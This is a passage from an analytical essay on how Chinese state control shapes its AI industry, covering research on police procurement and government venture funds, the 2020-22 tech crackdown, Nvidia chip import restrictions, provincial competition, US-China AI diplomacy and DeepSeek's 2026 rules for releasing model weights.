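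Three years after a contract in an area with few cameras, a firm had released about 5.8 more commercial products, after allowing for industry trends. In an area with many cameras, the figure was about 7.7. The difference of 1.9 products (margin of error about 0.8 to 2.9) is the estimated effect of richer data, equal to 20 percent of what the firms had produced before the contract. Richer data also led to 2.9 more products for government customers, a rise of 52 percent, so the firms expanded both kinds of work. Output in the two groups had followed similar paths before the contract, which makes it less likely that police in camera-rich areas had picked firms that were about to grow.

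A count of products doesn't measure their quality, although the results held when Beraja and colleagues counted only major releases. A more serious problem is that they inferred which data a firm received from the number of cameras, without observing it. In a later study of contracts, Cheng and Lim describe a police contract that required the supplier to delete the data and keep no copy of its tools. If such clauses are common and firms obey them, something other than data must explain part of the effect. One possible explanation is practice in handling large datasets. Beraja and colleagues found that firms with data-rich contracts wrote more software for storing and moving data, but accounting for this barely changed their estimate.

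Three of the same economists, with Andrew Kao, then studied why the police buy the software. In *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), they found that local police forces bought more facial recognition after political unrest. Places that had bought more of it then had less unrest in weather that usually brings people onto the streets. Two years after its first contract from a police agency in a restive area, a firm had released about 10 more products, an increase of 48.6 percent, some of them for commercial customers. Suppliers also became three times as likely to start exporting. The economists looked for harm to firms without contracts and found none.

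This fits poorly with the second view of fusion, which starts from the claim that a party concerned with its own survival will sacrifice growth for control. In facial recognition, the party's concern with survival created a market for new technology. But Beraja and colleagues infer the political motive from the timing of the purchases, and they describe the new products as generally small improvements rather than major inventions. They also mention the American military's role in creating the internet as a similar case in a democracy, so generous state demand may matter more than the type of government.

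Facial recognition is also an unusual product, because the police are a major customer and own the best data. Language models learn mostly from text that anyone can collect, and the party has as much reason to restrict what chatbots write as to buy them. The two studies are therefore good evidence that a state can speed up a technology it wants for itself, but much weaker evidence about language models such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

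### What fund managers think of state money

Most venture funds in China raise money from several investors, and the state is the largest of them. Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2023), in *Investing with the Government*, tested whether fund managers want state money. They worked with Zero2IPO, a Chinese company that sells data on the industry and introduces managers to investors. In late 2019, 688 fund managers, whose firms together managed nearly $1 trillion, each rated 20 hypothetical investors from 1 to 10.

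The survey randomly varied the investors' described traits, including government ties, so a consistent difference in ratings between investors with and without ties reflects the ties and not, for example, the investors' size. It told managers to assume that every investor was willing to work with them. Managers had a reason to answer honestly because Zero2IPO would use their ratings to choose which real investors to introduce to them.

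Government ties lowered an investor's rating by an average of 0.114 points on a ten-point scale. Managers also rated investors with more money higher, and comparing the two effects implies that the average manager would give up nearly $70 million of potential investment to avoid the ties. The dislike was strongest among the private funds with the best results and absent among state-owned funds. Managers disliked central government agencies most and had no objection to local governments, which can speed up permits and grant tax breaks. In later surveys, they complained mainly about political interference in investment decisions.

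The experiment is the best evidence that people who finance new companies see state involvement as a drawback, but it has limits as evidence about AI. The participants were fund managers, not start-up founders, and they rated hypothetical investors. They also answered before the crackdown on technology companies, and state money may look better now that private money is scarcer. Nor does their dislike of state investors by itself slow innovation. A good manager who can raise the same sum elsewhere loses nothing by avoiding the state, so the harm would come when the state is the only investor left.

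### What happens to the companies the state backs

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traces 1,863 government funds with about $912 billion through up to four layers of other funds to the companies that received the money. About 23 percent, or roughly $210 billion, went to AI firms, though the paper defines AI broadly enough to include 1.4 million registered firms.

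Government funds invested in poorer inland regions that private funds tend to avoid, and in AI companies with fewer software products than those private funds chose. After the investment, the state-backed companies increased their software output faster than the privately backed ones. When both kinds of fund invested in the same AI company, the government invested first in 71 percent of cases, according to *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had invested in the company directly than when the money came through other funds.

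This seems to contradict the claim that officials pick the wrong firms, but the pattern has other possible explanations. Fast growth is easier for the weaker firms that officials chose, since a company with one product doubles its output by releasing a second. Private investors may also follow officials because state backing protects a company, whatever its technical merit. Beraja and colleagues describe the pattern without claiming that government money caused the growth. The Stanford summary adds that it is unclear whether the innovation justifies the cost.

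The funds also grew for reasons that had little to do with technology. Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026), in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, date the boom to 2014 and attribute it to a reform of China's Budget Law. Some cities probably set up funds because the budget rules had changed, before they knew of any companies worth backing. The boom has slowed to an average of 115 new funds a year since 2019, less than half the earlier rate.

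Newer studies differ on whether state funds push out private activity. Isabelle Zhang (2025) compared 280 Chinese cities over 20 years and found that government venture funds increased early-stage investment but appeared to discourage people from starting companies overall. She attributes this to a flood of capital into the industries the government favours. By contrast, *Government Venture Capital* (2026), from Peking University's business school in Shenzhen, used records from a large Chinese bank and found that companies that received government venture capital borrowed and invested more, as did their suppliers and customers. Private venture capital did not have the same effect.

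Both findings can be true, because the bank's records cover existing companies, while the city comparison also captures people who never started one. A city could make its favoured robot maker and that company's suppliers richer while a would-be software founder in the same city finds that investors will fund only robotics. If so, Zhang's result is the closest anyone has come to measuring the harm that the second view predicts. But cities that set up funds may differ from other cities in ways her data do not capture, and perhaps few of the companies that were never started would have invented anything.

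### Party organisations and patents

Several comparisons of listed Chinese companies also link party organisations inside them to more patents, though they disagree on whether research spending goes up or down. Among private companies, the gain is largest for utility models, a cheaper kind of patent that protects small technical changes and gets little examination. State-owned companies that rewrote their charters between 2016 and 2020 to give their owners more control later filed about 13 percent more patents than other state-owned companies and received about 6 percent more invention patents.

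These results count against the idea that a party committee paralyses a company. But Chinese officials have long set patent targets and paid for patents, so a party secretary who passes on the targets can raise filings without any new invention. Large, successful companies also tend to have more party members. The studies cover manufacturers and other established firms, and there is no comparable work on AI laboratories, which usually show their progress through models and research papers.

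### The crackdown of 2020–22

Researchers can treat a sudden policy change as a natural experiment when it changes conditions for some people and not for others. China's crackdown on technology companies looks like a good candidate. If political control slows innovation, investment and the founding of companies should have fallen when the crackdown began and recovered when it ended.

The crackdown on technology companies began in November 2020, when regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company linked to Alibaba, at the last minute. The sale would have been the largest in history. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. That summer they opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi just after it had listed in New York, and a year later they fined it about $1.2 billion. Singer and Sheehan attribute the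 timing to the leadership's confidence. The economy had rebounded, growing by 8.4 percent in 2021, and many in the party thought China had caught up with the United States in important areas of AI.

That confidence ended in 2022, when growth fell to 3.1 percent and ChatGPT came out in November. The leadership then relaxed its controls. In April 2023 the internet regulator, the CAC, published draft rules that would have made developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data, which is practically impossible. Scholars objected in public and companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final rules in July were softer. Companies filed 64 generative AI services with the regulator in 2023 and 238 in 2024.

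Investment and the number of new companies both fell. Alibaba's American shares lost about 80 percent of their value between October 2020 and October 2022. Figures from the Chinese data company IT Juzi, published by the Financial Times in 2024, show that the number of start-ups founded each year dropped from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023. The 2023 figure is probably much too low, because such databases tend to find young companies only after they have raised money. Venture capital has not recovered. Singer and Sheehan report that funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier. China now has less venture capital investment than Europe, according to *China is turning away from a private-led system*, a Science|Business opinion piece that blames state direction.

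But other things were happening at the same time. China's pandemic lockdowns lasted until December 2022, and its property market was collapsing. Interest rates rose and technology shares fell around the world. Meta, which the Communist Party does not control, lost about three-quarters of its value between September 2021 and November 2022. American regulators were threatening to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges, and in October 2022 Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

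Regulators punished shopping, payments, ride-hailing and tutoring companies most. During the same years, the leadership wanted more investment in chips and AI, so some money and engineers may have moved from the punished industries into AI. If so, the crackdown could have helped the AI laboratories while hurting the technology sector as a whole.

The effect of loosening the crackdown is no easier to judge. Moonshot, StepFun and DeepSeek all began in 2023, after the loosening. But ChatGPT had come out the year before, giving founders an example to follow, and investors in many countries were looking for similar companies. MiniMax started in the middle of the crackdown. Funding stayed weak after 2023, possibly because investors still fear another crackdown or because American rules drove American investors out. No known study has separated the crackdown's effect on AI start-ups from these other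 causes.

In early 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 model restored the leadership's confidence, Singer and Sheehan saw signs that control was tightening again, although the economy was still weak. Founders now have reason to expect cycles of looser and tighter control, though the effect of these cycles so far is hard to measure.

### How far apart the models are

DeepSeek's R1 performed about as well as the most advanced American models when it came out in January 2025. By late September 2026 the best American models clearly led on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that combines several benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in its strongest setting. Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its own MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and the comparison it cited put the best models from Zhipu and Moonshot at 45 and 44.

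Those models have open weights, and Chinese companies keep some of their best models closed, so the true gap may be smaller than 12 points. The gap in points also can't be converted into a lag in months. Still, the Chinese models come from several companies and score close to one another, which suggests a shared obstacle more than one company's mistake.

The gap in private investment is much wider. According to Stanford University's AI Index, the 2025 total was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, or about 23 to 1. If Chinese laboratories came this close with so much less, it is hard to argue that state control has severely held them back, and they may even be using their money better.

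The ratio may exaggerate the difference. It counts investment in private companies but not what large listed firms spend themselves. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. The ratio also misses much of the money from Chinese government funds. Beraja and colleagues traced $210 billion of it to AI over about a decade. That is about $21 billion a year, more than China's entire private total for 2025, although their category includes many firms that are not AI developers. American firms' own spending is also left out, so the true ratio could be higher or lower.

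Chinese laboratories also benefit from following others, an advantage that investment figures do not capture. They can read published research, study competitors' products and avoid repeating failed experiments, so matching a result usually costs less than getting it first. A small gap in test scores can therefore exist alongside a larger gap in the ability to produce new ideas, which is the main subject of the second view.

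### Chips, money, people and politics

Four causes could explain why Chinese laboratories trail, and they should leave different traces.

| Possible cause | Who should suffer most | When the harm should appear |
|---|---|---|
| American chip controls | Laboratories that train the largest models | After October 2022, and more as stockpiles age |
| Shortage of private capital | Start-ups without a rich parent company | When foreign investors withdraw |
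| Loss of talent | Laboratories that need internationally mobile researchers | Gradually, as people leave or stop returning |
| State control | Prominent founders, and products that touch on politics | During crackdowns, and in work far from official priorities |

The evidence is strongest that chip shortages have slowed Chinese AI. Singer and Sheehan think the first US export controls had only a modest effect, because Chinese firms had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that the rules allowed. Later restrictions seem to have hurt more. In 2025 a shortage of high-end chips was reportedly delaying DeepSeek's next model. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that the bans on advanced chips were. The modest training compute of the largest Chinese models also suggests that chips are a constraint.

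Liang's statement deserves some caution, since a Chinese founder who named the party as his main obstacle would risk trouble. The chip shortage may also be partly a result of state control. American officials justified the chip export controls partly by the danger that Chinese firms would pass technology to the military, so fusion may be indirectly responsible for some of the harm.

Capital matters less to leaders such as DeepSeek, which could dictate terms to most of its investors, than to companies that are not yet well known. Since January 2025, American rules have restricted investment by Americans in some Chinese AI companies, so founders who lose access to American funds have fewer alternatives to state money. The dislike of state investors that Colonnelli and colleagues measured would start to matter for these founders.

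The evidence on talent is mixed. Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the people behind DeepSeek's main papers had never left China to study or work. If China can train such researchers at home, it depends less on persuading emigrants to return. The United States has also helped China keep talent by barring some Chinese students in 2020 and adding a $100,000 fee to new visas for many skilled workers in 2025.

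The new controls on staff could undo some of this. Besides the travel approvals that agencies reportedly introduced in 2026, Singer and Sheehan cite 2025 reports that authorities in Zhejiang province screened investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders and told headhunters to stop approaching its employees. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports because they knew things that could count as state secrets.

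Travel restrictions may help DeepSeek for a while by making it harder for competitors to hire its engineers. They probably hurt the wider industry, because engineers who change jobs take ideas with them. They could also discourage ambitious graduates, who might prefer a less famous laboratory that lets them travel. There are no good figures yet for any of these effects. Counting the engineers who leave would not be enough, because the count would omit those barred from travelling.

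Nobody has directly measured how state control affects frontier models. Chinese developers have to make chatbots avoid forbidden political subjects, which takes staff and testing. But the number of approved services has risen quickly, so large companies seem able to comply. Any larger slowdown would come from state control deterring founders from starting projects.

DeepSeek reached the frontier without state selection partly because Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, could pay for it. The fund had reportedly bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the US export controls. Few founders own a successful hedge fund, and DeepSeek's reliance on one suggests that the Chinese system had no obvious way to finance such a company.

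DeepSeek's success does not show that independence from the state caused it. DeepSeek drew on state-funded Chinese universities, and it released its best-known model, R1, before officials took much interest in the company. Its record since then, under closer supervision, will be better evidence about state control than R1 was, although it will be hard to separate the effects of supervision from those of the chip shortage.

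### Foreign restrictions and foreign users

Foreign governments quickly restricted DeepSeek. In early 2025, Italy's data protection authority blocked its app, Australia and Taiwan barred it from government devices, and South Korea suspended new downloads for about two months. Their main complaint was about the firm's relation to the state, since the app sent users' data to China, where firms must assist the intelligence services.

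On 19 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security made public a notice that forbids federal civilian agencies to buy products and services from DeepSeek and its affiliates, and requires them to remove any they already use. According to China Daily's *China opposes US restrictions on DeepSeek* (2026), China's commerce ministry called the restrictions discriminatory, said that Washington was using national security as a pretext, and urged both governments to use their new AI dialogue to manage differences. It also promised "all necessary measures" against any action that caused substantive harm.

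The lost sales are probably small, because few federal agencies are likely to have been paying customers. The larger harm comes from what other buyers conclude. A bank or hospital that works for the American government may drop DeepSeek to avoid questions, as some contractors may drop Anthropic. China Daily reports that the wording covers products DeepSeek developed, which could include an open model that an agency runs on its own computers, where no data would go to China. A ban that broad would suggest that Washington distrusts the developer as well as where the data goes.

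As Anthropic's case showed, a laboratory can lose one government's business and keep growing if it has enough other customers. Chinese laboratories have been gaining customers. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, calculated that Chinese developers accounted for about 17 percent of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, compared with just under 16 percent for American developers. On OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to many companies' models, Chinese open models' share of traffic rose from about 1 percent in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025.

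These figures are imperfect, because one company may download a model thousands of times and OpenRouter's customers care more about low prices than a typical government or bank does. Even so, many foreign users do not mind the party's hold on Chinese firms, or think that running the model themselves protects them. Open weights partly separate the product from the state behind it, because a user who downloads them no longer depends on a Chinese server. But a laboratory earns little from a model that anyone can run for free, so distrust may cost Chinese firms income from paid services even as their models spread. The backlash therefore seems to hurt Chinese firms mostly by limiting their access to chips and American capital, and less by driving away users.

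### What finding would settle the matter

The most useful evidence would come from comparing people in the same country at the same time, since the pandemic, interest rates and American sanctions affected everyone. A researcher could use public career records and company registers to follow engineers who worked at Alibaba, Ant or Didi in 2019 and engineers at similar companies that regulators left alone. If the two groups behaved alike before November 2020, but the first group later founded fewer companies or moved abroad more often, that would be strong evidence that political risk deters founders. If there were no difference several years later, the second view would be much weaker.

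Measuring how much political control over products slows innovation requires a different test. Officials scrutinize what models say about history, politics and society most closely, and their code and mathematics only slightly. If control seriously held models back, Chinese models should trail American ones by more on open-ended writing about society than on code, after adjusting for training compute. An equal lag on both would suggest that chips or money were the cause. The test would not detect research that laboratories avoided for fear of officials.

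A change in American policy could separate the effect of chip access from the other causes. If Chinese laboratories had the same access to advanced chips as American ones for several years and caught up, the party's involvement could not have been the main obstacle. If they had equal chips and comparable money but still produced fewer new methods that other laboratories adopt, state control or talent would be the more likely explanation, and the career records could help distinguish between them.

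## Does state control make a country act as one?

Advanced chips seem to have limited Chinese laboratories more than anything else, and they also provide the best test of whether the party-state and its AI firms act as one. In 2025 and 2026, China's largest AI firms wanted chips from the American designer Nvidia, while the party-state often preferred that they buy Chinese ones.

Acting as one can mean three things. A state may be able to stop a firm, for example by blocking a purchase or a product release. It may be able to direct a firm to do a particular thing officials have chosen. Or it may get the firm's best effort, meaning that the most capable engineers work hard on the state's problem and volunteer ideas officials would not have thought to request. Stopping is the easiest to check, because it can be observed, for example in whether chips cross a border. Officials can hardly order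 best effort, because they rarely know what the engineers could achieve and so cannot tell when the engineers are holding back.

### Beijing's limits on Nvidia chips

Nvidia designed the H20 as a weakened chip that it could sell in China under American export rules, but Washington began to require licences for it in April 2025. It started granting them in July. Fortune (2025) reported that a few Chinese customers had licences but that Nvidia booked no H20 revenue from China that quarter. The quarter ended in July, so the lack of revenue alone proves little.

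But Beijing was also discouraging purchases. On 31 July the internet regulator, the CAC, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 could be tracked or switched off remotely. Nvidia denied that it could. In September, according to the Financial Times, the CAC told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering another weakened chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October. In its 2025 financial year it had sold just over $17 billion of products in China, mostly H20s, according to Antena 3's *Beijingul a interzis un cip Nvidia*, a Romanian summary of Financial Times reporting.

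The case became a cleaner test in December 2025, when Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the US government took a 25 percent fee. The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, and Alibaba and ByteDance had expressed interest. Reuters' *Nvidia Aims to Begin H200 Chip Shipments to China by Mid-February* (2025) reports that Chinese officials held emergency meetings and considered requiring each H200 purchase to include a set ratio of domestic chips. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, citing The Information, reports that the NDRC, China's economic planner, and MIIT, its industry ministry, asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted and what for.

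In January 2026 the Chinese government reportedly told companies to pause purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips while it worked out import conditions. The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry* puts expected Chinese demand for the year at more than two million chips. By May the US Commerce Department had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but Beijing had not formally approved imports, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026). Chinese customs also banned a gaming chip that AI developers had been buying as a substitute.

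In July, Beijing relented slightly and planned to let selected firms buy limited numbers of H200s if they explained why a Chinese chip would not do, Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?* for the South China Morning Post. Analysts she quotes see this as a compromise that eases the shortage of training chips while Chinese chipmakers catch up. The total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), less than a tenth of the demand expected in January.

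ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries of H200 chips in August under case-by-case import licences. Washington had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. These figures come from unnamed people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, and it is unclear who owns the chips. A rough calculation shows how much computing power Beijing was keeping out. An H200 can do at most about 10¹⁵ training operations per second, and a large training run might achieve a third of that. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Beijing's draft export catalogue, 10,000 chips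 would need

10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 3.3 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 350 days.

The stock of chips in Hong Kong could in principle do the same work in six days, although nobody could link that many chips for one run, and many buyers would share them. Even so, the party-state's success at the border left the country's laboratories with less computing power. A state can make its firms follow one policy and be weaker as a result, at least until domestic chips improve.

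### How firms got around the limits

The firms complied with the import limits without any known public protest or lawsuit, but they did not give up Nvidia chips, and some bought them through intermediaries. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times its price a year earlier, which shows that smuggling could not meet the strong demand.

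The main alternative was to rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, mostly in South-east Asia. Beijing apparently tolerated this. Its import licences even required firms to keep most of their H200s off the mainland, which suggests that it mainly wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers' home market and cared less whether Chinese laboratories trained on American chips.

On 16 November the Commerce Department closed much of this route by restricting Chinese firms' remote access to advanced chips. Nvidia had already imposed a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese customers on its cloud partners, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). Zhipu soon fell behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year.

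*Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on unnamed sources, describes all three companies moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers. Tencent was considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget. Beijing had encouraged this shift for years, but Washington's rule did more to cause it. The shift may be hard to carry out because Chinese factories cannot make enough chips.

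Before the rule, Beijing was much less successful at directing the firms' spending than at blocking their imports. It wanted them to use Chinese chips for inference, which means running a trained model to answer users. But in October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards, mainly for inference. Nvidia warned partners that they might get only 5 to 10 percent of what they had requested, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. The firms were not defying an order, since MIIT had asked for their purchase plans in September and signalled that it might approve them, according to The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026).

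DeepSeek's experience shows another limit on state direction. The Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials encouraged DeepSeek to develop R2, the successor to R1, on Huawei chips, but that it ran into technical problems and went back to Nvidia. If that is right, DeepSeek did roughly what officials wanted, and the chips were the problem. *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025) suggests that Huawei later succeeded where DeepSeek had failed, by producing a censored version of R1 on about 1,000 of its own chips, but adjusting a finished model takes far less computing than training a new one.

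Local governments have also paid firms to comply. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that provinces including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres using Chinese chips, after technology companies complained that these chips used more power. A state that could simply order its firms to use Chinese chips would have less need to pay them.

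### Competing cities and provinces

Central agencies largely control chip imports, but cities and provinces do much of the work of attracting and supporting AI companies. Hangzhou has had the most celebrated success, with six startups known as its "six little dragons": DeepSeek, the robot makers Unitree and Deep Robotics, the games studio Game Science, the brain-interface company BrainCo and the design-software company Manycore.

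Jamestown's *Strategic Snapshot* attributes the six companies' success to decades of support from the province, the city and its districts. MERICS found that none of them came up through state procurement or guidance funds. Both could be right if the help came as cheap premises, tax breaks and a well-funded university nearby. But a city that supports hundreds of startups will also have supported the few that succeed, so we cannot tell from these six successes how much the support mattered. Game Science began in Shenzhen and moved to Hangzhou in 2018, so Hangzhou gained a company from Shenzhen without adding to China's total.

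In 2019 Zhejiang, the province around Hangzhou, became the first to adopt a "chain leader system". Its purpose is to get departments and companies to work together on one industry, usually in the following way:

1. The province chooses a supply chain, such as robotics, and makes a senior official responsible for it.
2. The official works with the heads of industry associations to find missing links, such as a part that local companies have to buy elsewhere.
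3. Local government recruits a company to make the part, or helps an existing one to start, with land, loans and quicker permits.
4. When departments disagree, the chain leader has the rank to settle the matter.

Jamestown regards the system as an extension of party-state control over supply chains. It probably makes Zhejiang more coherent, but other provinces have copied it. If each fills the same gaps within its own borders, the country ends up with many small producers of the same part. Officials whom the party judges on local growth have a reason to fill those gaps even without the system.

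In 2025 MIT Technology Review described hundreds of new AI data-centre projects across China and cited Chinese reports that as much as 80 percent of the new computing capacity stood idle. Many of the owners had little experience of AI, and some centres were in the wrong places or had the wrong chips for their customers. So some laboratories went without good chips while local governments and investors paid for capacity that sat idle. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and the following month an NDRC official promised to prevent "disorderly competition" in AI.

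The companies compete just as hard. In May 2024 ByteDance priced one of its models more than 99 percent below what it called the industry norm. Within days Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97 percent, and Baidu made two models free. Chinese officials call this kind of competition "involution", meaning that everyone spends more and nobody gains. The party's campaign against it covers solar panels and cars as well as technology. Low prices help spread AI through the economy, as the "AI+" plan intends, but they leave laboratories with less money for research.

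Food delivery, which involves some of the same companies, is a better test of the campaign. In 2025 the market regulator summoned Alibaba, JD.com and Meituan and told them to compete rationally. They promised restraint in August, but Alibaba's operating profit still fell by 85 percent in the quarter to September, largely because of its spending on fast delivery. In January 2026 the government opened a formal inquiry into the industry. Alibaba therefore went along with Beijing on imported chips in 2025 while spending on a price war Beijing wanted to end. The price war is harder to control because companies can change their prices and discounts every day and none wants to stop discounting before its rivals do, whereas customs officers can hold chips at the border.

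### Divisions in Washington

American policy on Nvidia also shifted repeatedly. The government restricted the H20, then allowed it in exchange for a share of the revenue, then approved the stronger H200, and then tightened policy with the November 2026 rule on renting. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over his personal conduct four days before that rule. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a news analysis, calls Huang a Trump ally and links the tightening to the scandal.

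Nvidia could not sell its best chips to Chinese customers without a licence, so Washington could block those sales. But the company persuaded the president to change the policy, and the government became a partner in its Chinese sales. Beijing also changed its position after Chinese firms told it how much they needed. On this issue, companies and officials influenced each other in both countries, as expected under the third view of fusion.

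Congress has tried to limit the president's freedom on chips. The GAIN Act, which the White House disliked, would have made chip companies serve American customers before exporting to countries such as China. Lawmakers left it out of the annual defence bill in December 2025. They also left out a measure that Trump and much of the industry wanted, which would have overridden state AI laws, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

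Republicans lost ground in the midterm elections of November 2026, but the new Congress does not sit until January 2027, so any effect on AI policy is still to come. Wu Xinbo, a scholar at Fudan University, told the state-run Global Times that the result had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. A Congress less friendly to Trump could hold hearings and pass chip controls, but he could veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

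State laws are another source of disagreement. The states have passed stricter rules for AI labs than the federal government has. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. California's requirements stand until a judge or Congress overrides them.

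US courts split over Anthropic, and the White House reportedly planned to promote the company abroad while the Pentagon was excluding it. A Chinese laboratory may also receive conflicting signals from the NDRC, which wants self-reliance in chips, and from a mayor who wants a famous model. The American disagreements are easier to see, and the losing side can go to court or wait for an election. China's leadership can settle a dispute between ministries if it pays attention, but it often does so after the provinces have spent the money, as their data centres show.

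### Promises made abroad

Coherence also matters when governments negotiate, because a promise about AI is worth little if the laboratories can ignore it. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that month.

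The agreement places no obligation on any laboratory. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας* (2026) that the channel had no start date, and that neither government had defined what counted as an incident or specified what it would share. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was far ahead and wanted to stay there, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

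US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the leaders agreed at the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese account is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together so that AI "always remains under human control", but does not mention a military agreement. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Bessent's version would extend that principle to conventional war.

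Both governments command their armed forces, so neither needs a laboratory's cooperation to keep this promise. Chips were harder to discuss. The new American rule took effect on the day of the meeting, and disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

To see what each government could enforce, suppose both went further and each promised that no laboratory in its country would publish the weights of a model that could break into well-defended computer systems without human help.

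China could probably enforce most of this quickly. The commerce ministry already learns of open releases of covered technology through registration, and the draft export catalogue would let it refuse a licence for a dangerous model. Officials could also phone the founder. The main gap is detection, because officials may not know what a laboratory has trained for internal use. An employee can also upload weights in minutes, and punishing the employee afterwards would not recover them.

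Washington would have much more difficulty because it has no general power to keep a model off the domestic market. The president could restrict foreign sales through export controls, but the January 2025 US rule on model weights exempted openly published ones. A laboratory could also argue that publishing weights is protected speech. A treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that even a ratified treaty does not automatically become law that domestic courts enforce. Congress would probably have to pass a licensing law. Without one, the government would have to rely on voluntary pledges such as the White House Accord.

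The other side also needs to know whether a government is keeping its promise. A breach in the United States is more likely to come out, since employees talk to reporters, companies sue, and Congress can demand documents. China has fewer such channels, so foreigners may doubt even an honest Chinese promise, especially given Beijing's record. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would support hacking to steal trade secrets for companies. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a time, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. China may therefore be better able than the United States to bind its laboratories, but less able to show that it has done so.

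### DeepSeek's policy on its strongest models

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published rules on when it would let the public download its models. According to Exame, DeepSeek will assess each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control. It will also test models with its online safeguards switched off, because the downloaded weights do not include them.

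DeepSeek will place each model at one of three levels, which the business site Inc. Russia (2026), in a news item, describes as follows:

| Level | Capability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open models | Standard checks |
| L2 | Equal to or above the best open models, but below the leading closed ones | Further assessment and approval from the company's ethics committee, possibly with a staged release |
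| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | A documented safety margin; otherwise DeepSeek may delay the release, limit some abilities or substitute another version |

DeepSeek judges online access separately from the release of weights, so it could sell a model through its website while keeping the weights private. It has not announced that it will withhold any particular model. The best Chinese open models trailed the American leaders in September 2026, so most of DeepSeek's models would presumably fall below L3. But DeepSeek rates each area separately, so a model that is ordinary overall could reach L3 for cyberattacks.

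In July DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company would open even its strongest models, according to Russian-language accounts quoted by the newspaper Argumenty i Fakty in *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* (2026). Within five months the company's formal position had changed, and he may have changed his mind too.

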